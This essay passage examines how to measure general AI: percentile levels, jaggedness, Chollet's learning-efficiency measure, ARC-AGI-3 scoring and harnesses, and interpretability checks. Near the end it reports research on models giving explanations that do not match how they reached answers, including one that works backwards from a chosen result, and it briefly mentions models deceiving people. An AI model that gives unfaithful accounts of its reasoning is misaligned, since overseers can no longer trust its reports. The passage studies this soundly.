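A system's overall level is the highest level it reaches on enough of the tasks. Suppose two systems are tested on 100 tasks. The first is at the 60th percentile of skilled adults on all 100. The second is at the 95th percentile on 60 of them and no better than an unskilled person on the other 40. If a system has to reach a level on 51 tasks, the first system is Competent and the second is Expert. If it has to reach the level on 90, the first is still Competent but the second drops to Emerging.

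The wording of *Levels of AGI* allows both readings. It says that passing "the majority" of the future benchmark is enough for practical purposes. Shortly afterwards it predicts that the required share will be very high, though probably below 100 percent, since individual people also perform unevenly and we still call them generally intelligent. It also says that a tester can show that a system is *not* an AGI at some level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. This only works if the tester finds enough of them, because a system can fail a handful of tasks and still meet a pass mark of, say, 90 percent.

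Real systems are uneven enough for this to matter. Meredith Ringel Morris, the lead author of *Levels of AGI*, returned to the problem with mostly different colleagues in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026). They use "jaggedness" for how much a system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one. They measure it by taking a model's score on each task, subtracting the human average and dividing by the standard deviation of the human scores, a measure of how much those scores vary.

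Their worked example uses two tests. On a 2025 mathematics competition, human entrants averaged 6.24 points with a standard deviation of 3.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2 percent with a standard deviation of 22.8, and Gemini scored 41 percent. This gives

$$\frac{13.2 - 6.24}{3.5} \approx 1.99 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{41 - 64.2}{22.8} \approx -1.02$$

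If human scores follow a bell curve, the model is in roughly the top 3 percent on the mathematics and the bottom 16 percent on the puzzles. It would rank as Expert on the mathematics and below Competent on the puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro, the next model in the series, scored 75 percent on the puzzles, about half a standard deviation above the human average. On the same assumption, that score would be near the 68th percentile, so Gemini 3 Pro would be at least Competent on both tests. Two tests are far too few to support an overall level, and Morris, Altman and colleagues present them only as an illustration. The comparison groups also differ. People who enter a hard mathematics competition are highly selected, so the same mathematics score would rank even higher among adults in general.

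Morris, Altman and colleagues mention longer lists of tasks, such as O\*NET, a US government database with 232 work activities, and ESCO, a European classification with about 14,000 skills. They worry that such a list is either too large to use and interpret or a selection that nobody can fully justify. Lists of job skills may also go out of date as AI changes the jobs.

Levels of AGI also asks for tasks that people value in real life, which makes ranking harder. Morris and colleagues want to include open-ended and interactive tasks, which they expect to be more realistic than ordinary AI benchmarks, but they acknowledge that these are hard to benchmark and may need qualitative evaluation. Each tier above Emerging requires a program to reach a percentile or beat everyone, and a qualitative evaluation doesn't necessarily produce a ranking. A panel might agree that a program's letter of advice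 is clear, accurate and a little cold without being able to say what share of advisers it beats. This is likely to happen more often as the benchmark becomes more realistic.

Whether the people in the comparison have tools can also change the result. Morris and colleagues think comparing a self-driving car with a driver who lacks modern driver-assistance technology would be less informative, because the realistic alternative is a driver who has it. They suggest that the right comparison may depend on the task. The 2026 jaggedness paper compares models with unaided people and calls this a simplification. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, DeepMind's later framework, proposes giving people and systems the same tools. It also changes the comparison group from skilled adults to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

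In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) warn that claims about "human level" often mislead because the people tested come from a narrow population. They try to adjust scores to the world population instead. This would avoid having to decide who is skilled, but a system could then rank very high on a specialised task just because few people have ever learned to do it.

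*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, June 2026) audits AGI definitions by how well each kind could settle a public dispute over whether AGI has arrived. It rates each kind low, partial or high on five criteria. Levels of AGI gets "high" for making breadth part of the definition and for its clarity about autonomy, which it grades on a separate scale from tool to independent agent. It gets "partial" for whether it can be turned into an agreed test, how stable its rules are over time, and how precisely it states the human standard. On the human standard, Aguilera Briones says that the mapping from percentile to level "requires further specification".

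In one sense the mapping is already exact, since a system at the 92nd percentile of skilled adults on a task is Expert on that task. But the framework lacks the steps before and after it. A tester first has to decide who counts as skilled and how to rank their results, and afterwards has to combine the levels on many tasks into one. The audit's brief remark doesn't distinguish these steps, but the examples above suggest that both need work.

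Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and assigned the scores, and he says that independent raters still have to try the method. He also notes that Google DeepMind wrote the framework and still helps choose its benchmarks and revise it. He doesn't take this as evidence of bias, but it would matter if a regulator or a contract relied on the result.

### The safety argument for judging by capability

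People who worry about dangerous AI have another reason to prefer capability tests. CeSIA's *Intelligence*, part of the online textbook AI Safety Atlas, questions whether it matters how a system gained a dangerous capability. If a program can deceive people or plan an attack, the risk exists whether it has "real understanding" or has only picked up sophisticated patterns. The textbook makes the same point about consciousness and about learning efficiency, the kind Chollet measures.

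It also quotes advice from Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, to "talk about capabilities, not intelligence" when discussing AI risks. Her reasons are partly about communication. People define intelligence differently, associate it with consciousness, or dismiss the risks because nobody has defined intelligence well. Asking whether a program can break into a bank's computers avoids these problems.

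The argument seems right. A program that can break into a bank can harm the bank's customers whether or not it is truly intelligent. But it doesn't follow that safety researchers can ignore processes, for two reasons.

First, the mechanism can help them predict results that nobody has tested, as it did for the bookkeeping program that looked for round numbers. Second, a system's capabilities are only part of what makes it dangerous. CeSIA lists other variables, including what a model tends to do by default and how often it gets around safety measures.

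Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse from misalignment. In misuse, a person deliberately uses a system to do harm. A capability test can help a lot here, because if the system can't help with the harmful task, there is little to prevent. In misalignment, the system knowingly does something its developers didn't intend. An honest mistake could produce exactly the same output, such as a confident wrong answer, so telling the two apart requires some evidence of what the system knew. Shah and colleagues include interpretability among the techniques that could strengthen their defences.

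The safety argument also supports percentiles less than it supports capability tests in general. Morris and colleagues link their tiers to risks, suggesting for instance that Expert AGI would probably bring job losses and that the most extreme dangers are most likely to emerge at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels. This is plausible as a rough guide, but a program that is worse than most professional hackers might still break into a badly protected network, and it could try thousands at once. A criterion-referenced test of which kinds of network the program can break into would be more useful for assessing that risk than its rank among hackers, which is at best indirect evidence.

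### A percentage of all cognitive tasks

CeSIA tries to make the two dimensions of Levels of AGI more precise by quantifying each. It suggests saying, for example, that a system "outperforms 75% of skilled adults on 30% of cognitive tasks" instead of arguing about whether it is "human-level". It estimates that GPT-4 outperforms roughly half of skilled adults on perhaps 15 to 20 percent of cognitive tasks, such as basic writing and coding, and that AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, outperforms all humans on roughly 0.01 percent of tasks.

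Morris and colleagues had said only that the language models of 2023 were Competent at "some tasks". To turn "some" into 15 to 20 percent, the textbook would need a list of all cognitive tasks, or at least a way to draw a fair sample of them, and it gives neither.

If chess is a single task and makes up 0.01 percent of the list, the list has 10,000 entries. AlphaZero also plays Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), so if each game is one task and the three together make up 0.01 percent, the list has 30,000. O\*NET's 232 activities are far too few, since a single activity is 0.4 percent of them. ESCO's 14,000 skills are closer to the right number, but ESCO describes what people do at work, so it leaves out a lot of other mental activity.

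On a list of 10,000 tasks, 15 to 20 percent would be 1,500 to 2,000 tasks on which GPT-4 does better than the median skilled adult. By the usual formula for sampling error, a random sample of about 900 tasks would be enough to estimate the share to within 2.5 percentage points, but each task would need its own group of skilled adults and its own rule for ranking results. With only 100 tasks, the margin would be about 7 points, and an estimate of 17.5 percent would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 10 to 25 percent.

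A bigger problem is that the share depends on how finely one divides the tasks. Suppose a list has ten tasks, and GPT-4 beats the median skilled adult on two of them, writing and coding. Its share is 20 percent. Now suppose someone splits writing into ten tasks, such as letters, summaries and speeches, and does the same for coding. If GPT-4 passes all of these, its share rises to 20 out of 28, or 71 percent, though the model hasn't changed. One could weight tasks by importance or by how much time people spend on them, but these two weightings would also give different shares.

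Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think this problem has no solution. They understand general intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. There are very many possible goals and environments, and they think any way of sorting and weighting them into a single scale would be arbitrary. One model of general intelligence might give a system a score of 3.56, but there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different score.

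This seems correct about precise figures, but some comparisons don't depend much on the choice of list. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess programs are narrower than people on almost any plausible measure. GPT-4 can do far more kinds of things than AlphaZero, however one counts them. If one system does at least as well as another on every task anyone has thought of, and better on some, then no weighting of those tasks will rank it lower. The weighting can decide the result when each system is better at something, as is usual when people compare a language model with a person.

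## ARC-AGI and the measurement of learning efficiency

François Chollet thinks skill at tasks is the wrong thing to measure, so no list of tasks would satisfy him, however carefully weighted. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that developers can give a system almost any amount of skill by building in knowledge or adding training data. We may learn very little from that skill about how the system would do on a task that nobody prepared it for.

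Chollet's main example of built-in knowledge is chess. In the 1970s many researchers thought that a program would need planning, learning and other general abilities to play well, because people use these abilities. Deep Blue later beat Kasparov with methods that were useful only for similar board games. We can infer that a person who plays brilliant chess is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing the game, but Deep Blue's skill came from its engineers. He compares such a program to the paper on which someone has written a proof.

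With enough data, developers need to build in very little knowledge. Chollet imagines a table that stores video-game situations with a good move for each, and handles a new situation by finding the most similar stored one. With unlimited generated data, this table can master any video game. It resembles Block's machine, except that it can ignore small differences between situations. Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 were much the same. OpenAI Five, for example, beat top players of the game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play, but within days of its opening to the public, ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it.

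### Skill divided by what went into it

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. The definition takes into account priors, which are the relevant information the system has before it starts on a task; experience, which is the relevant information it gets from practice; and generalization difficulty, which is how far the test goes beyond the practice.

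He measures all three using the lengths of computer programs, relative to the shortest program that does the task well enough. The priors $P$ are the share of this program that the system's initial state supplies. The experience $E$ adds up the new and relevant information in each step of practice, as a fraction of this program's length. The generalization difficulty $G$ is the share of this program that is still missing given both the system's initial state and the simplest program that handles every practice case.

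The simplest rule that fits the practice cases may lack something needed for the test. Suppose the practice cases are the number −0.75, labeled "false", and the number 0.15, labeled "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. This rule fails if the test includes −0.1 and the correct label is "true". A program that stores both practice cases and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, but it is longer than the simplest rule.

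In simplified symbols, the intelligence of a system is

$$I = \operatorname*{average}_{\text{tasks}} \left[ v \cdot s \cdot \frac{G}{P + E} \right]$$

where $s$ is the level of skill the system has to reach and $v$ is how much we value that skill. (The full formula also averages over different courses of practice and gives no credit for those that don't produce the skill.)

Consider two bookkeeping programs that both end up finding 90 wrong entries out of 100. Let $P = 0.2$ and $G = 0.5$ for both. The first absorbs every lesson at once and needs $E = 0.3$. The second has to see each lesson six times. The formula counts a repeated lesson as experience for a learner that hasn't absorbed it yet, so the second program has $E = 1.8$. This gives

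$$\frac{0.5}{0.2 + 0.3} = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.5}{0.2 + 1.8} = 0.25$$

On this task, the first program is four times as intelligent as the second, although they would get the same mark on a test of skill. A third program that already contained everything it needed would have a $G$ and a score of about zero, and so would Block's machine. An experienced accountant who takes the bookkeeping test would also score about zero, so the formula only makes sense for tasks that are new to the system.

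I made up these values, and real ones would be hard to get because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that performs a given task.

 

In practice, Chollet recommends comparing only systems that can learn the same tasks, aim at the same level of skill and start with similar priors, and then seeing which needs less experience. A language model and a person don't start with similar priors. Joscha Bach complains about language models reading the whole internet, but Chollet's formula counts only the information relevant to the task, so it penalizes them less than counting everything they read would. The formula also leaves out the computing power, time and energy a system uses, though Chollet says these could be added.

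Pei Wang, another researcher on general AI, makes such limits central to his definition of intelligence, which he gives in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". In his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he explains that an intelligent system is finite, is open to new information and works in real time. A system that already has all the knowledge and resources it needs has no reason to adapt, so Block's machine fails Wang's definition too.

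Wang judges adaptation by whether a system would achieve its goal if the future resembled its past experience, not by whether it actually succeeds. A bookkeeping program that fails because the tax rules changed overnight may still have adapted well to everything it had seen. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, partly because that is closer to how we talk about intelligence in animals and human experts. Success is also much easier to observe than what a system could reasonably have predicted from its experience.

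### Is this a test of process?

One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) had always thought of intelligence as a capacity, and points out that acquiring a skill is a process. Chollet's measure is process-based in that the score depends on a system's history, including its practice, but the score does not depend on the system's mechanism. Two programs that learn equally fast from the same starting point get the same score, even if one reasons methodically and the other works in a way no human would recognise.

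One could also call fast learning a capability, since a tester can observe it in a system's behaviour. However, the tester also has to know what the system was trained on before the test. A program that learns from 30 ledgers looks the same as one that was secretly trained on a million and only appears to learn from the 30. Chollet's benchmark addresses this by using tasks that no test-taker should have been able to practise.

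### From puzzles to games

The benchmark is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, whose first version is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, each made up of an input and an output. In one puzzle, the inputs contain part of a diagonal line and a red obstacle. In the outputs, the line continues until it hits the obstacle, then bounces off. The test-taker gets a new input and, without being told the rule, has to construct the output from scratch, including its height and width. The test-taker gets three attempts, and every cell has to be right.

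The puzzles require only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, such as small numbers, simple geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and block each other. Chollet chose this knowledge because he thinks people have it more or less innately, so a machine can start with similar priors. Each puzzle has its own rule. Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private.

The ARC-AGI-1 score is only the share of puzzles solved. The test is meant to hold experience constant, rather than measure it, by giving every test-taker the same few examples. It is a capability test that Chollet hoped only an efficient learner could pass, though he warned that it might have shortcuts.

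For several years, AI systems did badly. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of handwritten operations. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, credits the first real progress by language models to OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer. In March 2025 the foundation released the harder ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about 300 seconds each instead of 30.

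Then its testers noticed something odd in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the grids as numbers, and it referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This is the colour code of the ARC puzzles, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that the model's training data included a lot of ARC material. It adds that a developer could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results. If so, developers had bought skill with data on the very test that Chollet designed to prevent it. (A correct grid also doesn't show which rule a model used, which other researchers have investigated by asking models to state their rules.)

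ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The screen is a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so players have to find out what the keys do, what they control and how to win. In one maze-like game with guards and moving patrols, they also have to work out what the guards do. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

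The foundation published 25 of the 135 games as a demonstration and keeps the other 110 private. It made the private games harder and deliberately different from the public ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished it. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person can solve all of them.

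### How the scoring works

A system's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it takes compared with people who are also playing for the first time. The foundation calculates it in four steps:

1. For each level, rank the people who completed it by their number of actions and take the middle person's count as the human baseline, $h$. If two people share the middle, take the higher count.
2. If the system completes the level in $a$ actions, its level score is $\min(1.15,\, h/a)^2$. If it doesn't complete the level, it gets zero.
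3. Average the level scores within a game, giving the first level a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on. The result can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the system completed.
4. Average over all games.

Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 20 actions. A system completes the first three in 20, 40 and 20 actions and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 1, so its score for the game is

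$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.25 + 3 \times 1}{1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5} = \frac{4.5}{15} = 30\%$$

The limit in the third step would be 6/15, or 40 percent, so it makes no difference here. Because of the squaring, a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets only a quarter of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. The foundation stops a run at five times the human median, when the level is worth at most 4 percent anyway. (Its paper gives the maximum for a single level as 115 percent, but the formula squares 1.15, which makes about 132 percent.)

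The human percentile that a score of 100 percent represents depends on how many testers complete each level. If all ten testers complete a level, the baseline is the sixth-best result, and a system that does slightly better beats five of the ten. If only two complete it, the baseline is the second-best result, and such a system beats nine. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's game logs that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games, not 100.

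*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), an earlier report on the competition, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. But the action count includes the actions a player needs to carry out a plan as well as those it needs to learn the rules, so a slow learner can tie with a fast one by planning better. The count also excludes computation, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that a system can compute for as long as it likes between actions. Wang would presumably object, since his definition of intelligence includes working with limited time and computing power.

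The score measures part of $E$ in Chollet's formula but not $P$. A model may have read about thousands of video games before it starts. The novelty of the private games is supposed to make that knowledge less useful, but nobody has measured how much it still helps.

The games may also not test the same thing in people and in models, because people see a coloured picture while a model gets the screen as text. The subtitle of *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* attributes systems' performance on ARC-AGI-3 to perception rather than planning. *ARC-AGI-3* had argued the opposite. In one of its tests, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored zero on a variant of one game, then 97.1 percent after a team from Duke University improved the software around the model without changing what it could perceive. This shows that reading the screen as text doesn't make such games impossible, but it could still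 make them harder.

### One model, two scores

When the benchmark launched, the best model, Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. Semafor reported that Chollet said at the time that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. By late July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 percent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two sets of results for OpenAI's new model on the same 55 private games. The two sets differed in the harness, the software around a model that handles its tools, memory, prompts and context.

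| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can write notes to itself and must select which ones to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between requests in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and condense long conversations to fit the context window.

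OpenAI had tried both features on GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move from only its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

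The standard harness may have hidden an ability that Astra already had. The human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so the adapter makes the comparison with people fairer in that respect. Its features are also general, since OpenAI uses them in ChatGPT and they contain no advice about how to play games. By contrast, the Duke team developed its software while looking at a few of the public games, and Opus 4.6 scored zero with it on another game, so the designers probably supplied some of the intelligence behind its 97.1 percent score.

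On the other hand, ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to win under the standard conditions, where everything it needs is available if it takes good notes. Deciding what to remember is arguably part of intelligence. The standard harness is also better for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent, which is still an enormous improvement in a few months.

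Astra can learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as people when it uses its provider's memory features, but it does much less well when its own notes are its only memory. It is therefore incomplete to credit this ability to "the model". The first result is the relevant one for what a business could do with Astra, since any developer can use these features, according to TNW. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as inaccessible to rival developers. These accounts can both be true if the features are open to OpenAI's customers but don't work with other companies' models.

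It isn't clear which feature of the adapter matters more, preserving private reasoning or handling long conversations, because ARC Prize's scores don't separate their effects. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 percent, 34 points more than its best score on the standard harness. There should be little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so the handling of long conversations may account for much of the gain.

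The claim that Astra beat people also comes from runs with the adapter. At maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. But the 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted.

Later results support the same conclusion. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 percent with a provider adapter by December. The company Tufa Labs won the foundation's own competition, whose entries must run offline, with 72.56 percent. It had also won a small preview in 2025 with 12.58 percent. The competition entries are weaker evidence of general intelligence than Astra's scores because their developers built them to play ARC-AGI-3. On ARC-AGI-2, the winning score rose from 24.03 to 91.25 percent in a year.

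### Claims that AGI had arrived

At the launch of Astra on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would look back and say AGI was created "about this time", and perhaps with this model. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived" and that 400,000 more of its processors were about to come online, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story*. Semafor noted that Huang had already said in the spring that AGI was here, when no leading model scored even 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3, so what he meant by AGI can't have depended on this test.

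The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. The society, which organises research conferences on AGI, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed. These range from Turing's imitation game to a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would count success on eight as strong evidence of generality. The society found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions. For the imitation game, it had to use results from earlier GPT models.

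Astra scored 97.6 percent on a set of research-level mathematics problems but 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. Percentages from different tests aren't directly comparable, so these scores don't show that Astra is worse at automation than at mathematics. But they make it hard to say what a near-perfect score on one test implies about the others.

The society also discusses a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI announced the proposed solution within days of these claims. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and verify it. The society warns against crediting Astra with everything that OpenAI's systems can do together. This is the same mistake as ignoring the harness, since both use evidence from one system to support a claim about another.

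ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. TNW reports that its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote, "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize says it made clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. In 2019, Chollet had already listed as a weakness of the original ARC that nobody had shown whether success on it predicts success at anything else. These earlier caveats count against reading Knoop's statement as the retreat that Chen and colleagues complain about, in which sceptics ask for more each time a system succeeds.

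The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Under this definition, a system that can't learn a game ordinary people pick up in a few minutes is not an AGI. Learning all 55 games shows that a system can acquire one kind of skill, in small worlds with fixed rules and a definite way to win. ARC Prize says it is now looking for ways to evaluate open-ended innovation, where there may be no winning screen or obvious way to count moves.

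## Checking how models reach correct answers

To find out which idea led a model to a correct answer, researchers have asked models to explain their answers, traced the computations inside them, and given them new tasks that the right idea would make easy.

### Asking models for their rules

ConceptARC is a set of 480 puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI-1. Its designers based it on 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside", and tried to make every puzzle easy for people. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, either as text, with a digit for each colour, or as images. The models had to return both the finished grid and the rule behind it. The researchers compared these responses with grids and rules from people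 who had solved the same puzzles as images in an earlier study.

The researchers graded the rules by hand. They called a rule "intended" if it captured the designers' idea, "unintended" if it fitted the examples in some other way, and "incorrect" if it didn't fit them. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude wrote almost exactly that. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the digit that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This fits every example, but the digits are only labels, so the rule is unintended. o3's rule was to remove all the smallest objects, which didn't fit the examples.

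The table gives results for models with a medium amount of reasoning and access to Python. For the text puzzles, the last column is calculated from the published percentages.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rules among correct grids | Intended rules among all puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 57.3% |
| Claude, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 46.0% |
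| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 14.4% |
| Gemini, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 23.5% |
| People, images | 73.0% | 74.0% | unknown |

On text, o3 produced slightly more correct grids than people did, but about 27 percent of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 percent of people's. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, a 2023 paper, reports accuracy of 91 percent for people and 25 percent for GPT-4. Beger and colleagues' figure for people is lower, probably because they count only first attempts.

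The comparison with people is less certain than these figures suggest, because the graders couldn't classify another 19 percent of the rules that people gave for correct grids. Of the rules they could classify, 91 percent were intended. If all the unclassified rules were unintended, people would be barely ahead of o3. That seems unlikely, but the gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 20 percentage points. The last column has no figure for people because nobody collected their rules for incorrect grids.

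The models also rank differently by accuracy than by the rules they state. o3 solved 20 percentage points more of the text puzzles than Claude, yet the two stated the intended rule about equally often, because Claude more often stated it but produced the wrong grid. With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced a correct grid, largely because they misread the size of the grid or the position of objects in it. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy can overestimate a model's competence on text and underestimate it on images.

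A model can solve the same puzzle in different ways on different runs. When the researchers ran a sample of 48 text puzzles three times, each model's rule got the same grade all three times in only a little over half of the cases.

### An explanation that doesn't match the mechanism

A stated rule is good evidence of process only if the model used it. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule would produce the model's grid in 92 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the model and the format. This is reassuring, but a model could find the grid in some other way and then write a rule to fit it.

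In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) report a clear example of such a mismatch in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the model. This network contains 30 million "features", many of which correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or the idea of a capital city. The researchers traced how these features influenced one another on a particular prompt, then suppressed or swapped them in the original model to see whether its answer changed.

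In one test, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced its features for Texas with those for California, its answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". The model must therefore have used Texas as an intermediate step, although the researchers also found a more direct path to the answer.

For the sum 36 + 59, the researchers found two parallel paths in Haiku. One estimates the total, and the other works out its last digit from the final digits, 6 and 9. Together they give a number in the nineties that ends in 5, which must be 95. But when the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one, then adding the tens.

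The model probably learned to explain sums from the many texts in which people explain them. It had to learn separately how to do the sums, and ordinary training doesn't force its explanation to match the method it uses.

Haiku's explanation would have passed the check on ConceptARC, because carrying the one does give 95. But when several methods give the same answer, a rule that matches the answer doesn't show which method the model used. A match is much better evidence when other methods would give different answers. For example, Gemini stated a strange rule about sorting shapes by size and colour, and its grid was wrong. If the rule would produce exactly that grid, the match would be hard to explain unless Gemini had used something like the rule.

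Written working can mislead in the same way. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's plain-language post about the research, mentions a mathematical example in which Claude first settles on the number a calculation should reach, then works out steps that lead to it. Someone who read only the steps would think they had produced the answer.

Tracing has limits too. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are successes. The readable network is also an imperfect copy of the model. A team at MIT has a different account of addition. According to a summary by IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, the team found that language models represent numbers as helices, or corkscrew shapes, and add them by rotating the helices. It isn't obvious whether the two accounts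 describe the same computation, but in both, the models don't add as people do.

### Giving the model new work

A tester who distrusts a model's explanations can change the task and check whether its accuracy falls. In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in the ARC puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "&". This should make no difference to someone who understands the puzzles, but GPT-5.2's average accuracy fell from 79 to 65 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23 to 15 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers suspect that training on ARC puzzles had made the model rely on the digits.

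Alternatively, the symbols may have made the grids harder to read without affecting the model's ability to find rules. Millière and Rathkopf describe a similar dispute over puzzles of the form "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?". Language models did much worse when experimenters scrambled the alphabet. Some researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that the scrambled version requires counting letters, which models do badly without tools. Settling the matter for ARC would require testing separately whether GPT-5.2 can copy and describe grids made of symbols.

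A less disruptive test keeps the format and adds more cases. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the 16 concepts. They made 1,600 puzzles, each with three worked examples and ten test grids instead of the usual few. The best of eight openly available language models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5 percent of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93 percent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 percent.

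If Qwen had the same 63.5 percent chance of getting each grid right, it would complete all ten in about 1 percent of puzzles. It evidently has a reliable method for some puzzles and an unreliable one for many others. Some failures may be copying errors, since every cell of a large grid has to be right. Still, a model that always had the right rule but miscopied one grid in twenty would complete all ten in about 60 percent of puzzles.

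Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, went further and changed the question. Their model is the astronomer Johannes Kepler. Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, and could predict their positions very well without knowing why they move that way. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity. His law says that the force between a planet and the sun is

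$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted orbits in solar systems it had never seen. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of simply repeating the planet's last position.

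They then tested whether it had got as far as Newton:

1. Train the model a little further on a small number of examples in which the correct output is the force on the planet, instead of its next position.
2. Have the model predict the force at other points.
3. Search by computer for the formula that best fits those predictions.

If the model had been tracking masses and distances, it should need few examples to learn the force, which is a simple function of both. Its predictions for our solar system were poor. On a larger set of simulated systems, the researchers drew five samples of its predictions and got five different formulas, all nonsense. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance. A simple comparison program received the true masses, positions and velocities and averaged the two most similar known cases. Its predictions led to Newton's law all five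 times.

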